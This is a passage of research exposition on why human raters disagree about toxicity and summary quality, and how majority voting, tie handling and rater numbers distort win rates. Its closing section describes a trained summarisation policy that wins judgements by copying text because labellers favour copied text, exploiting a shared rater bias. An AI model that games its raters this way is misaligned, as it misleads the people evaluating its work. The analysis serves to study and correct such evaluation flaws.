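Raters of summaries seem to disagree mostly because the summaries are close in quality or because they have different views about which fault matters more. Disagreement about toxicity can also depend on who the raters are. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.27 for a large toxicity dataset, compared with about 0.49 among Welbl and colleagues' raters.

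In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. The 18% comes from a regression on ordered categories, so it probably refers to odds. If so, a man would have a 45% chance of rating an answer above a given level of toxicity when a comparable woman had a 50% chance. Political orientation and ethnicity had no significant effect on toxicity ratings.

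The paper also reports that raters disagreed on about 85% of items, but this counts any difference on a five-point scale as disagreement. If three raters independently gave an item's most likely score 60% of the time, and otherwise went one point higher or lower with equal probability, they would disagree on 77% of items by this measure, although their scores would never differ by more than two points.

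Group differences explain only part of the disagreement. Alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group that Ali and colleagues compared, so raters disagreed even with others in their own group, such as women or conservatives. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that a model best predicted the spread of ratings on disputed texts when its input included each rater's identity as well as their demographic details.

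Whether members of a targeted group rate content as more toxic than outsiders do varies by group. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did, but rated content targeting Asian people as less toxic than Asian raters did. A study that ignores these differences when recruiting raters could overestimate the toxicity of some content and underestimate that of other content.

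Combining ratings by majority vote can hide such differences. *A Scalable Multi Task Learning Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements* (2026) argues that this practice, which is common in toxicity datasets, suppresses the views of minority groups. Suppose a text offends every member of a group that makes up 20% of the rater pool, and nobody else. The average toxicity rating will be 20%. Adding raters makes the majority label more stable but less likely to reflect the minority's view. A majority of three randomly chosen raters will call the text toxic about 10% of the time, a majority of five about 6%, and a majority of a large panel almost never.

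Ali and colleagues used DPO to train models on the same ratings combined in different ways. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. But the full data had about three ratings per item, so the larger number of labels may explain part of the benefit.

*Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) argues that uneven representation among moderators gives some groups less protection from comments they find toxic. It compares rules for combining several moderators' decisions. Each comment has only about five raters, so a model estimates most of the decisions needed for this comparison, partly from Perspective API scores. The toxicity ratings from each group are real, but Perspective's errors could affect the estimated decisions.

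Three raters per text, the minimum that Welbl and colleagues used, may be too few for a reliable comparison. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) looked for the best balance between the number of texts and the number of raters per text. For a toxicity dataset, the best number of raters per text on one measure was 9 if the analysis ignored individual raters' habits across texts, and 20 if it allowed for different sets of raters working on different batches.

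### From individual choices to a win rate

A win rate also depends on how researchers count ties. When Lu and colleagues' raters compared Quark with DExperts, they found Quark less toxic in 14% of pairs and DExperts less toxic in 10%, and had no preference in the rest. Quark's win rate is 58% if ties are excluded, 52% if each tie counts as half a win, and 14% if ties count as losses.

Forcing raters to choose doesn't solve the problem. Suppose system A is better in 45% of pairs, system B is better in 15%, and the remaining 40% are equal. Splitting the equal pairs evenly gives A a 65% win rate. If raters instead always choose the longer text in those pairs, and A's text is always longer, A's win rate is 85%.

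Majority voting makes a lead look bigger. If each labeller independently prefers A with probability q, a majority of three prefers it with probability q²(3 − 2q). On TL;DR, the RL-only policy's win rates of 80% over the supervised-plus-RL policy and 96% over the references could therefore correspond to 71% and 88% for a single labeller. The difference would be smaller if some posts were easy and others hard, and would vanish if labellers always agreed. A majority win rate is not directly comparable with one based on single judgements, like those that Stiennon and colleagues reported.

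Majority voting reduces independent mistakes but strengthens a bias that labellers share. Suppose a policy's summaries are exactly as good as the references, but each labeller automatically picks the copied text in 30% of comparisons. A policy that always copies will win 65% of single judgements and, if labellers judge independently, 72% of majority votes among three labellers.

Testing a policy with the labellers who supplied its training data can inflate its win rate, because they reward the copying it learned from them. Copying would give it no advantage over lead-3, a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the post. This may help explain how a policy that beat the reference summaries 96% of the time could still lose to lead-3.

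Using different raters for the test would remove the effect of habits peculiar to the first group, but not of habits most people share, such as trusting confident text. Detecting the effect of shared habits requires checking the summaries against the source, which is slower. Ziegler and colleagues did this when they read 30 summaries per system for accuracy.
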